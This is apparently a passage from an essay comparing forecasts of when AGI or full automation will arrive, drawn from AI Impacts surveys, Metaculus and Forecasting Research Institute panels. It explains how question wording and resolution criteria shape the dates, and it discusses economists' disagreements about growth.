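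AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions. In this analysis, the median expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents the answers better than a single date would, and combining the questions avoids the need to choose between two wordings that ought to mean the same thing.

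Forecasts on Metaculus are much earlier. In late July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question requires one system to pass several tests. For weakly general AI, these include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second, harder question includes assembling a model car.

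The date on which such a question resolves is a last-task date for a very short list of tasks, since AI must pass every test. If a system had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four unrelated tests by a certain year, it would have only a 41 per cent chance of passing them all. The date may also depend on whether anyone runs the tests. An AI company has little commercial reason to train its best model on a video game from the 1980s, so a question could stay open long after AI had gained the ability the question was written to track.

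The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters). Its AGI question requires AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

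The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and their median estimate of that chance is 80 per cent. Multiplying 80 per cent by one half gives a chance of only about 40 per cent that AGI arrives by 2050. This is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but it implies that the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is some years after 2050.

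The question is also about what the panellists will say, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this caused confusion over an earlier result, which the institute had reported as a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism, the institute explained that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say that a rapid-progress scenario was the best match. These are very different claims, because if everyone were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose that scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

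Asking a panel to judge still has the advantage that nobody has to write a test that developers can optimise for. But panellists may raise their standards as AI improves, and the date would then move even if AI developed exactly as they had expected.

| Forecast | What must happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a short set of tests | 2028 |
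| Metaculus, first general AI system (July 2026) | One system passes a harder set, including physical work | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
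| AI Impacts, all occupations (2023) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The AI Futures Project's automated coder would require less than most of these events, because it covers only the engineering part of AI research. Someone could expect an automated coder within a few years, agree with the institute's panel about AGI in 2050, and believe that machines will never do every occupation. These beliefs could all be correct, even though the first two dates are more than 20 years apart.

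### Disagreements that remain under one definition

Changing one thing at a time helps show whether people disagree about words or about the world. The AI Impacts survey drew on the same population of researchers for both questions, so the 69-year gap comes mainly from the wording.

Forecasts also differ when the wording stays the same. In AI Impacts' combined analysis, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of automation by 2048, but about a quarter of the experts put it at 1 per cent or less. These experts disagree about how AI will develop. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts had not changed the definitions, so researchers probably became more optimistic about AI's progress, although differences in who answered may also have contributed.

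The dispute between Jones and Bayesian Investor is mostly of this kind, because both predict economic growth. New definitions would not narrow the gap between Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 and the 13 per cent growth in Jones's fastest simulation. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the gap to when general-purpose robots arrive. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation has them arriving at least a decade later than he expects.

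A smaller part of their dispute is about which tasks growth requires. Jones and Tonetti name jobs that people may keep for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of those jobs that growth requires. He allows that dementia care and sport might resist automation but doesn't think they would hold growth back. If people still ran every kindergarten in 2035, he could say that growth had never required that job. He would need to name the necessary tasks in advance for the prediction to be a fair test.

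Coey also thinks the wider disagreement between economists and AI researchers is largely factual. He notes that AI company leaders expect large effects within decades or even years, while in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, output is only 4 per cent above trend by 2040. He thinks the two groups disagree mainly because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint.

Forecasters could make this disagreement easier to test by giving both a pivotal date and an outcome date. Suppose two people expect machines to take over AI research in 2032. One expects economic growth of 10 per cent a year by 2040, and the other not before 2080. They agree about the capability but differ by at least 40 years on how long the remaining tasks will limit its effects, which is the main disagreement between the weakest-link and critical-capability views. If both had forecast only "AGI by 2032", readers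 could not have seen that they disagreed.

Jones makes a prediction that needs no arrival date. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Someone could accept that forecast whether they thought the decisive year was 2030 or that there would be no decisive year.
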